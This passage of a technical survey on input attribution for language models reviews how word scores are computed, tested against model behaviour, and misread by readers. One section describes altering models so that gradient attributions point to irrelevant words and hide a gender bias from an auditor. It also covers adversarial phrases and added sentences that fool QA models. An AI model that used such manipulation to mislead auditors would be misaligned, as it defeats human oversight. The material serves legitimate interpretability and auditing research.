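The first derivative is an ordinary gradient, and one backward pass computes it for all the pieces. Gradient methods use only this derivative. The later terms account for the difference between the gradient's estimate and the effect of actually removing a piece, but calculating them all directly would take far too much computation.

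Liaw and colleagues estimate them with random vectors. For the second-order term, let $H$ be the table of all second derivatives and $g$ a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. One modified run gives the product $Hg$ without computing $H$ itself. Multiplying entry $i$ of the product by $g_i$ and averaging over many random vectors gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Hg)_i\,g_i\big]=\sum_j H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[g_jg_i]=H_{ii},$$

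because the terms with $j\neq i$ average out to zero. The same random vectors serve every piece of context at once. A similar calculation with complex numbers handles the higher terms.

The method estimates all $n$ leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The number of runs it needs is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the length of the context. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the number is roughly 200 times an unknown constant, so the method could save runs when the context has many hundreds of pieces or more. The guarantee holds only if the higher terms shrink fast enough, a condition the researchers call stability. They also prove that no method of the same general type can do substantially better under that condition.

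Their small experiment used a language model with about one billion parameters and a context of 12 short news items, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. They asked the model for the colour. They computed the exact effect of removing that item and used 8 random vectors per trial to estimate the effects of removing the other 11. The higher terms shrank as the theory requires, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that removing each of the 12 items in turn might have been faster. Even perfect estimates would have the same flaw as leave-one-out. If a second item had also given the colour, both might have scored close to 0.

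## When word scores misdescribe the model

Input attribution has worked best for debugging. Researchers use the scores to guess at a fault in the model, then change the input to test the guess.

### Finding the words a model ignores

Mudrakarta and colleagues' 2018 study covered three models, including the image model that they misled with empty phrases. In that model, the highest scores usually went to words such as "what", "how" and "there". To see how little of the question the model needed, the researchers deleted everything except the words that most often scored highest. With only the word "color" left, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy, though it kept about 44% with no question at all, by guessing from the image. They also replaced the subject of each question with a noun that had low scores across the whole set, such as "copyrights" or "mornings". The answer stayed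 the same for 75.6% of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

The second model answered questions about tables by choosing a short series of operations, such as taking the first row and printing a name. The researchers scored the question's words separately for each operation. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the model chose the operation "first", and "gold" scored high for that choice. The answer was right only because the table happened to list the nations in order of rank. On tables altered to remove such shortcuts, the model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

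They also attacked this model with empty phrases. Two phrases built from high-scoring words, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", together cut its accuracy to 5.6%, and adding two more cut it to 3.3%. Two phrases built from low-scoring words, "please answer" and "do you know", cut it only to 27.1%. The fair comparison is between the two pairs, 5.6% against 27.1%, which is still a very large gap.

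The third model was a reading-comprehension model. Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed in 2017 that adding a sentence to a passage can fool such a model even when the sentence doesn't answer the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues looked at 1,000 of these attacks, 508 of which had worked. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the others. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", a sentence about the mayor of Bracco had no effect, but the same sentence with "Melfi" in place of "Bracco" changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than the phrases, since a sentence that repeats more of the question might fool the model more often regardless of the scores.

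### Predicting answers to altered passages

Changing a highlighted word may not change the model's answer, although a user who sees the highlight may suppose it would. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested this assumption in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. In one example, a model correctly answered yes when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Two attribution methods gave high scores to "documentary" in the descriptions of both films, which suggested that the model had compared the descriptions. But when the researchers replaced one or both instances of "documentary" with "romance", the model still answered yes every time.

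They built 50 sets of four passages like this from HotpotQA and recorded whether the model's answer ever changed within a set. To predict this from the scores on the original passage alone, they added up the scores of the words being compared and predicted a change if the sum exceeded a threshold.

Another 50 sets used "bridge" questions, which identify their subject indirectly, for example as the father of a certain goalkeeper. For these, the researchers added sentences that answered only the main part of the question, and predicted whether they would lead the model to a wrong answer. A third test used 276 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD collection, with added sentences like Jia and Liang's. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

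| Basis of the prediction | Yes-or-no questions | Bridge questions | SQuAD with added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| Archipelago | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

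The last two methods score pairs of words. Layer-wise attention attribution, which the researchers devised, applies integrated gradients, one layer at a time, to the attention links that carry information between words. A pairwise score can connect "documentary" in the passage with a word in the question, while a score for "documentary" alone can't show what the model matched it with, if anything.

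LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all did better than the model's own confidence, so their scores carried information about the model's behaviour. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same questions. With 50 questions, each one counts for two percentage points, and the new method's lead over SHAP is only one question on bridge questions and six on yes-or-no questions.

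All the methods missed the effect of paragraph order. When the researchers reordered the paragraphs, the model often gave a different answer. They suspect that it had learned to favour certain positions, since the answer tends to be in the first paragraph. Neither word scores nor pairwise scores can show this, because reordering doesn't add or remove words and the order itself doesn't get a score. Ablation doesn't help either, since the remaining words stay in their original order. The table model's reliance on row order was visible only because that model chose explicit operations, one of which was "first".

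### Deleting the low-scoring words

If a highlight marks the words that matter, deleting the unmarked words should leave a question that still makes sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction. They scored each word with gradient times embedding, deleted the lowest-scoring word, and repeated this on the remaining words as long as the model gave exactly the same answer. They also tried deleting other low-scoring words at each step to find the shortest possible remaining question.

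On SQuAD, an average of 2.27 words of each question remained. One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" According to the passage, Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The model still gave this answer when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Unlike the model, people answered much less accurately when the questions were reduced. The researchers showed crowd workers either the full or the reduced form of 200 questions that the model had answered correctly. The workers' F1, which measures how far an answer's words overlap with the correct ones, was 80.6 on the full questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones. Other workers compared each reduced question with a version shortened to the same length by removing words at random, and preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

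Feng and colleagues blame these results mainly on the model rather than the scores, and one of their examples supports them well. A passage says where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The lowest-scoring word was "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same correct answer with almost the same confidence. So the low score was accurate, and a highlight that left "Broncos" unmarked would have shown the user a real problem with the model.

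According to Feng and colleagues, the model is confident about "did" because it was never trained to be uncertain about broken questions. They trained it further, rewarding it for spreading its probability across many answers when given a reduced question. Its accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the average reduced question grew to 4.97 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and the workers' F1 on reduced questions rose to 51.6, still far below their 80.6 on full questions. Training on randomly shortened questions did not produce this improvement. The scoring method was the same before and after, so the improvement must have come from the change in the model.

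Word scores can also change drastically when one word is deleted. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score at one step. After the researchers deleted a single low-scoring word, "advertisement" had the lowest score. As with the two interchangeable clues, low scores on single words don't show that all of those words could be deleted together without affecting the prediction.

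### Inputs unlike anything in training

A question-answering model's training data doesn't include the question "did" or most of the other inputs that ablation creates. Ye, Nair and Durrett point out that masking part of a question often turns it into nonsense, and that nobody has clear expectations of what a model should do with nonsense. Integrated gradients has a similar problem because the vectors between the baseline and a real word don't correspond to any word.

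How much text a method removes seems to affect its accuracy. Archipelago scores a few words by masking nearly everything else. In the yes-or-no test, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. LIME also removes words but usually leaves more of the text in place, and it was right 72% of the time. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

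One solution is to replace words instead of removing them, as with "documentary" and "romance". Another is to train the model for gaps. Feng and colleagues used extra training to make a question-answering model unsure when words are missing. Madsen and colleagues trained the language model Steerling-8B to fill in masked positions, so that it can handle missing words. Its developer, Guide Labs, reports that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison reflects the model's other interpretability features as well as the masking.

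### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can rank the words of the same question quite differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six such methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had met this problem in their daily work, and the study found no principled way in which they resolved it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlations in that comparison were below 0.5, even between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

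The 2026 paper argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising. For instance, a plain gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, so there is little reason to expect them to match on a neural network. Disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output number, divide the text into the same units, and use the same baseline and the same kinds of alteration. A method that ranks the words differently on each run, even with fixed settings, is more worrying. This can happen with LIME and sampled Shapley values because both depend on random removals.

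*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that attribution methods agree more often. Developers can adjust how much agreement the training requires. Users would see fewer conflicting highlights, but this doesn't make the highlights faithful, because methods that use the same information about a model can all be wrong in the same way.

### Models altered so that gradients mislead

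Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered models so that the predictions stayed almost the same while the gradients pointed to irrelevant words. In a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the first word of the review had the highest gradient score 8.3% of the time before the change and 99.5% after it. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, the figure rose from 7.9% to 98.3%, so checking one method against the other would have shown them in agreement.

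The effect was weaker for question answering. In a SQuAD reader, the first word of the question had the highest gradient score 0.5% of the time before the change and 49.0% after it, while the reader's accuracy stayed at 77.0%. With integrated gradients, the first word scored highest 5.6% of the time both before and after.

A simple calculation shows how a model can keep its outputs while its gradients change. Add a small ripple to a score $f(x)$:

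$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+\varepsilon\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad \tilde f'(x)=f'(x)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the ripple changes the score by at most 0.01 but can change the slope by up to 100. Integrated gradients adds up the slope along a path, so the ripple's rises and falls largely cancel. With a single input, the ripple changes the result by at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues explain the method's resistance more generally. Two models with the same output for every input get the same integrated gradients, and the altered models nearly met this condition.

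The researchers considered a developer who wants to hide something from an auditor. They built a model that relied heavily on gender to classify biographies as those of surgeons or physicians. After they altered it, gender pronouns had lower gradient scores than the average word, although integrated gradients still exposed them. Integrated gradients can also fail, however. When the researchers also trained the original film-review model to have small gradients, the first word had the highest integrated-gradients score 47.8% of the time.

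This alteration doesn't affect LIME and SHAP, which don't use gradients, but other researchers have fooled them by different means. Wang and colleagues didn't know whether a single model could fool every method, and they recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. Most users have no reason to suspect deliberate tampering, but the experiment still matters to them because it shows that a model's accuracy is no evidence that its gradients point to the right words.

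### What the impossibility theorem rules out

These failures all involve particular models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity.

Let $\phi_j$ be the score of feature $j$ of an input $x$, and let $\mu$ be the baseline, either one fixed input or a distribution over many. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for $x$ and its average output on the baseline:

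$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score it would give if the model were $f_j$ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to trust them.

Now suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. There are two candidates, for example that the output stays flat and that it rises. The user decides between them by looking only at the scores. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first candidate when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the candidate. The theorem states that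 for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit, so using the scores can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline's weight lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in either way near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

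A model $f$ with one feature shows why word scores can misdescribe a model. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the feature's score at $f(1)-f(0)$, regardless of how $f$ behaves between or near those points.

| Model | Score | Behaviour near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=x$ | 1 | Rises |
| $f(x)=\min(1,2x)$ | 1 | Flat |
| $f(x)=1$ | 0 | Flat |

The first two models have the same score but behave differently near the input, while the last two have different scores but behave identically there. With more features, the same construction works for each feature separately because of linearity, and any rich class of models contains such pairs.

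The theorem concerns what a user can conclude without knowing more about the model, so it doesn't show that the scores for a particular trained model are misleading. If the model is linear, the scores are exactly right. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably separates flat from sloping behaviour if the change is small enough. It also doesn't cover leave-one-out, whose scores need not add up to a particular total. Complete scores still correctly divide the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline.

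Because a worst-case result might matter little if bad cases were rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear score had the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases, meaning it was positive where the model's output was falling or negative where it was rising. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of whether a feature affected the output and in which direction. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

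None of these experiments used text. The theorem covers features that vary continuously, and the researchers say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. The numbers in a word's vector vary continuously, but a word that is either present or absent has only two states. In the documentary test, integrated gradients predicted the model's behaviour 72% of the time, against 52% for the simplest guess. This result is consistent with the theorem, because a method with no guarantee can still work on a particular model.

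### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then running the model enough times to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a range $\delta$, choose $n$ random values in the range and check whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, this test never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

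$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

For $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, the term in brackets is 0.6, so five runs detect an effect about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The researchers calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features at once, such as the ten pixels of a watermark.

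Questions about words often take less computation to settle, because only a few alternatives matter. Checking whether a model compared two films takes three more runs, with "romance" replacing the first "documentary", the second, or both. Ye, Nair and Durrett established the right answers for their test this way, and the best attribution method predicted 84% of those outcomes without the extra runs. Running the model on the changed text is better than reading the scores if someone already knows which change to try.

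### A test with a known right answer

Most tests of attribution have no agreed right answer. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test that has one, using prompt examples. In one task, a language model saw examples in which "aa" became "aaaa" and "hh" became "hhhh". These fit either of two rules, adding two letters or doubling the number. Only one other example, in which "vvv" became "vvvvv", showed that the rule was to add two. The model then had to transform "i" into "iii".

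An attribution method passed if it ranked the deciding example in its top two, because a model needs that example and one other to work out the rule. With ten examples in the prompt, a random choice would pass 20% of the time. The study used five tasks of this type and a simple look-up task, with 360 questions each, and six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The researchers first trained the models on the tasks and counted only questions the models answered correctly.

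Ablation, which here means removing one whole example at a time, generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the best was usually the simplest, which measures only the size of the gradient and ignores the word's own vector. Integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy of the gradient methods on all six tasks. The researchers suggest that the cause is its path from zero to the real prompt, since an input halfway along that path may no longer pose the same task. Every method did badly on three of the tasks.

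Ablation should have been nearly perfect, because the tasks have no unique solution without the deciding example. To see why it wasn't, the researchers removed that example and checked what Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, did. The table gives the results in percent, and Rule A is the first rule named in each row.

| Task | Correct without the deciding example, when rule A is right | Correct without it, when rule B is right | Ablation puts it in the top two |
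|---|---|---|---|
| Letter by position, or the odd one out | 98.0 | 0.5 | 58.2 |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5 | 65.5 | 93.1 |
| Judge by verb, or by object | 100.0 | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| Judge by verb form, or by first word | 98.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
| Judge by adjective, or by capital letters | 68.5 | 31.5 | 59.0 |

In three of the tasks, the model nearly always followed rule A when nothing in the prompt showed which rule to use. Rule A was right for half of the questions. On those, the model would have given the same answer without the deciding example, so ablation could identify that example only by luck. If ablation succeeded on the other half and picked at random on this half, it would pass $0.5+0.5\times0.2=60\%$ of the time, and the actual figures for these tasks are slightly lower. This explanation works less well for the last task, where the model's preference was about as weak as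 in the adding task, but ablation passed only 59.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% in the adding task.

Where the model had a strong preference, ablation probably didn't make a mistake. A careful person would need the deciding example, but if the model would have answered "by position" anyway, the example made no difference to its answer, and a low score is faithful. The "known right answer" is based on what the task requires, which may differ from what the model did.

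The study also compared attribution with asking the model which example was the most informative. With larger models, asking worked better on some tasks, while gradient methods tended to get worse. With 50 or 100 examples in the prompt, the model's own choice became less accurate, while the gradient methods held up fairly well. The models were small by current standards, and none had the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. The researchers left out LIME and SHAP, and acknowledge that their tasks favour ablation.

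A default rule affects ablation in the same way as the remembered facts in *Cited but Unused* (2026), because in both cases the model can still answer without the removed text. Removal scores in that paper did little better than chance at revealing where a claim came from.

### Is input attribution worth having?

Some AI safety researchers conclude that input attribution has little practical use. The scores describe the model's response to one input, so they are little help in predicting its response to inputs of a different kind. A developer can also learn anything the scores suggest about that one input by changing it and running the model. Earlier work on the image models partly supports this view. Before Mudrakarta and colleagues calculated any scores, other researchers had fed such models fragments of questions and found that a fragment was often enough to settle the answer.

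The debugging results are the best defense of word scores. A developer can't try every change, and the scores help narrow down which ones to try. Few people would guess that "in not a lot of words" does far more damage than "please answer", but researchers used the scores to find phrases like the first. The scores don't have to be faithful every time for this purpose, because a developer can catch a wrong suggestion by running the model a few times.

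This reply would be stronger if any of these studies had compared testers who were given the scores with testers who spent the same amount of time with the model alone. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much work the scores saved. The models in the 2018 study are also far simpler than today's language models.

Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest showing the scores to users too, since knowing which words the model ignored could help them decide whether to trust an answer. This might well have helped with the Broncos question. But a user in the middle of a Quizbowl question has only the highlights, whereas a developer who sees "Broncos" unmarked can replace it with another team's name and check whether the answer changes.

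## How readers interpret highlighted words

Readers see the scores only as coloured words. The developer chooses how to turn scores into colours, and that choice can change what readers conclude about the answer.

### From scores to marked text

Suppose someone asks a model, "Which Apollo 11 astronaut never walked on the Moon?" The right answer is Michael Collins, but the model answers "Neil Armstrong". The table gives invented scores for this answer. Words with positive scores made "Neil Armstrong" more likely, and words with negative scores made it less likely.

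| | Which | Apollo | 11 | astronaut | never | walked | on | the | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Threshold 0.30 | | marked | marked | | | | | | |
| Threshold 0.10 | | marked | marked | marked | | marked | | | marked |

With a threshold of 0.30, the user sees only "Apollo" and "11" marked. The model seems to have identified the mission and named its most famous astronaut, and the user can't tell how it used the rest of the question. With a threshold of 0.10, "astronaut", "walked" and "Moon" are marked too, but "never" is still unmarked. The model then seems to have missed the word that reverses the question, which gives the user a good reason to reject the answer.

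Neither interpretation fits the scores. The word "never" made "Neil Armstrong" less likely, but the other words outweighed it. This interface highlights only words with positive scores, so it leaves "never" blank. The word "the" had no effect and is also blank, so the user can't tell which of the two words affected the model.

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the SHAP scores for a film review that calls the plot shaky but the script memorable. The model correctly judged the review to be positive. "Shaky" scored −0.39, slightly further from zero than "great" at 0.37, but a display of only positive scores would leave it out.

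A second colour for negative scores would solve this problem, provided the calculation has kept the minus signs. Some gradient methods produce a number $u_{jk}$ for each of the $d$ entries in the vector of word $j$, and a program has to combine them into one score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways of doing this:

$$\text{mean}_j=\frac1d\sum_k u_{jk},\qquad L_{2,j}=\sqrt{\sum_k u_{jk}^2}.$$

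If a word's two entries are 0.3 and −0.3, their mean is 0, which leaves the word blank, but their $L_2$ score is 0.42, which may give it a strong colour. An $L_2$ score also can't be negative, so it never shows that a word counted against the answer.

Language models often split words into pieces, so whoever designs the highlights must also choose how to combine the pieces' scores. If "astro" scores 0.08 and "naut" scores 0.07, their sum passes the lower threshold but their average doesn't. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a procedure that first drops the minus signs, then adds up the scores over the answer's tokens and combines the pieces of each word. In the Apollo example, "never" would then score 0.18 and pass the lower threshold. With nearly the whole question marked, the user might think "never" supported the answer.

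Developers also often normalize the scores to use the full colour scale. Dividing the Apollo scores by the largest one, 0.42, raises "walked" to 0.33 and "astronaut" to 0.36. All five words from the last row of the table now pass the threshold of 0.30, up from two. If a developer normalizes each question separately, every question gets one word in full colour, even when no word mattered much. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, avoided this problem by dividing all their SHAP scores by 0.405, the largest in the dataset.

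### How many words to mark

Researchers have used many different cutoffs to decide which words to highlight. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists studies that marked the top 5, 6 or 10 words, and one that counted every word scoring above 0.1 as important. The paper notes that scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences, so a fixed threshold marks fewer words there. Marking a fixed number of words can mean that one word is highlighted and another with almost the same score is not.

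Their alternative marks the peaks, which are words that score higher than both neighbours and the sentence's average. In the Apollo question, these are "Apollo", "walked" and "Moon" (counting the question mark as a final word with a score of 0). "11" has the second-highest score but isn't a peak, because "Apollo" is next to it and scores higher.

Kamp and colleagues tested this rule with six attribution methods on a model that judged how two sentences were logically related. The rule marked an average of 4.5 words per example for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people asked to mark the important words chose about four. The methods agreed only slightly more often under this rule than when they always marked four words. Agreement generally rose as the number of marked words approached the length of the text, so some of the disagreement between methods may come from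 the cutoff.

### What readers take from the colours

Readers judge a highlighted word's importance by more than its colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences each from English reviews. The shade of red on each word supposedly indicated how much it had influenced a model that judged the review's sentiment. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The shades were actually random, so the researchers could separate the effect of colour from the effects of the words themselves.

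Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other things also influenced the ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight characters. The researchers suspect that this is because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, perhaps because the workers were also judging the review themselves.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, as did words that ranked low in colour within their sentence.
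- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and sentence order. A third, with 60 English speakers, used real integrated-gradients scores and again found effects of word length and colour rank.

The researchers report most of these effects as curves and significance tests, but the German study allows a rough estimate of one effect's size. Writing a word entirely in capitals raised its rating by roughly one point out of seven, though this estimate is uncertain. It is based on an increase of 1.9 units on the scale underlying the ratings, where one rating point covers about 1.7 units on average. Capitalizing only the first letter added about a quarter of a point. Capitals had no significant effect in the first English study.

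Some workers' comments show that they let their own judgement override the colours. One gave a red full stop a rating of only 3, unsure why punctuation would matter. Another saw a very faintly coloured surname and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". The first comment worries me more because highlights are most useful for debugging when they mark a word that shouldn't matter, such as "how" in the image model from the previous section. A reader who discounts those words will miss the fault.

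Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections in their third study. One replaced the shading with a bar chart that gives every word the same drawing area, which removed the effect of word length. The other used the results of the first study to lighten words that people would probably overrate and darken those they would underrate. It removed the upward drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither correction fixed most of the other effects, including that of colour rank. The colour correction can also give two words with the same score different shades, which could mislead a reader who doesn't have the usual biases.

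### The effect of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the colour of one word, such as "New", affects how important its neighbour, such as "York", seems. They repeated the rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. They showed random shades to 64 participants and shades based on SHAP scores to another 36.

When the shades were random, the colour of a neighbouring word affected how important people rated a word. If the word on the left belonged to the same phrase, its colour pulled the rating towards it, so a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made the rated word seem less important. The researchers suggest that people take in a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other.

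With SHAP shades, only the right-hand neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect, and it moved some ratings closer to its own shade and others further away. The neighbour effects were also much weaker statistically than those of colour or word length. I think the study gives good evidence that neighbours can matter, but a developer couldn't use it to predict how a particular highlight will be misread. Jacovi and colleagues didn't test a correction, but they question whether explanations should score single words.

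Readers may also expect scores to be more consistent from one sentence to the next than they are. After seeing "memorable" with a SHAP score of 0.48 in the film review, a reader might expect equally positive words to score at least as high elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found that this held in other reviews only 3.1% of the time. Common words such as "the" and "of" look unimportant in many highlights, but their scores were close to zero only 64% of the time.

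### What a highlight cannot express

Some information about the model would be missing even if every reader interpreted the colours correctly. Consider a model that handles "never" properly. The word "walked" on its own adds 1 to the score of "Neil Armstrong", while "never walked" subtracts 1, and "never" has no effect without "walked". With $w$ and $n$ equal to 1 when "walked" and "never" are present,

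$$f(w,n)=w(1-2n).$$

Shapley values average each word's effect over both orders in which the words can be added. If "walked" comes first, it adds 1, and "never" then subtracts 2. If "never" comes first, it adds nothing, and "walked" then subtracts 1. So "walked" gets 0 and "never" gets −1. Even a display with a second colour for negative scores would therefore leave "walked" blank, although "never" has no effect without "walked". The scores also don't show which word "never" reversed.

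Pairwise scores, like those in the documentary test, can show such connections. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes them as a table with an entry for each pair. Some methods give a pair two scores, one for each direction, and the nine words of the Apollo question would then have 72 scores, too many to show by colouring the question. Another option is to score pairs of phrases instead of pairs of words.

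A highlight also can't mark something that isn't in the text. In one example from Hong and Roth, the question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the right response is that the passage doesn't give the answer. A written explanation can point out the mismatch, while a highlight could at most mark "Western" and leave the user to work out why.

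### Grouping words into units

One way to show how words work together is to score them as a unit. If "never walked" is a single unit in the example above, it gets a score of −1 and one colour. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose the units, which can be words or phrases. The tool then removes random sets of these units to estimate a Shapley value for each.

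In one tool's worked example, GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against a restaurant because its only dish was steak tartare and the customer didn't like raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the right two sentences, but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that there was only one dish. The user then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", which got high scores. The tool also measures how quickly the prediction changes as it removes or adds the highest-scoring units. This fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

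Ten people used the tool to make explanations for tasks that included questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA. Four experts then compared some of these explanations with ones from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the most helpful of the three each time. They preferred the human-made groups 64% of the time, MExGen's units 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. They chose the human-made groups most often for HotpotQA (75%), perhaps because its passages state many separate facts.

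These percentages come from at most 40 choices, since there were four experts and ten sets of explanations. They also measure which explanation the experts liked, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A user who chooses the units could keep regrouping the words until the highlight matches what they already believed. Boyle and colleagues include the fidelity score partly to prevent this. Someone in a live Quizbowl game would have no time to regroup words. The four novices in the study also found the tool harder to use than the six people with machine-learning experience did.

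### Turning scores into sentences

Heat maps of word scores can be hard to use. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students rated several displays of a language model's workings, and the heat map got the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5. Written explanations may be easier to understand. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues studied a program that detects fake reviews and had 166 people compare word highlights with explanations written by a language model. Participants rated the written explanations higher on measures such as understandability, trust and persuasiveness. However, the researchers designed these explanations around the signs that people look for in fake reviews, so the ratings don't show that the explanations described the program accurately.

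Hong and Roth also compared ways of putting scores into words, using their test in which one language model predicts another's answer to a second question. GPT-5-mini made the predictions for 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. For some explanations, they inserted the top-scoring text into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on...". For others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote it more fluently. They compared these with rationales, which are explanations that the model writes itself, either after its answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

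The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top-scoring text, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

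The more fluent version did much worse than quoting the sentence. Adding the top word to the sentence also made predictions less accurate. Step-by-step reasoning helped the most, but much of its benefit came from information about the passage. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain in predicting Llama's own answers. In the example about the Office of Eastern Medicine, the reasoning includes an explicit statement that the passage doesn't mention the office, which nearly reveals the answer to the second question.

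Reasoning can also mislead the predictor when the model's answer doesn't follow from it. One question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. The model answered "El Temür", but its reasoning was that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a different man, Kusala. GPT-5-mini switched its prediction from "El Temür" to no answer, probably because it relied on this reasoning.

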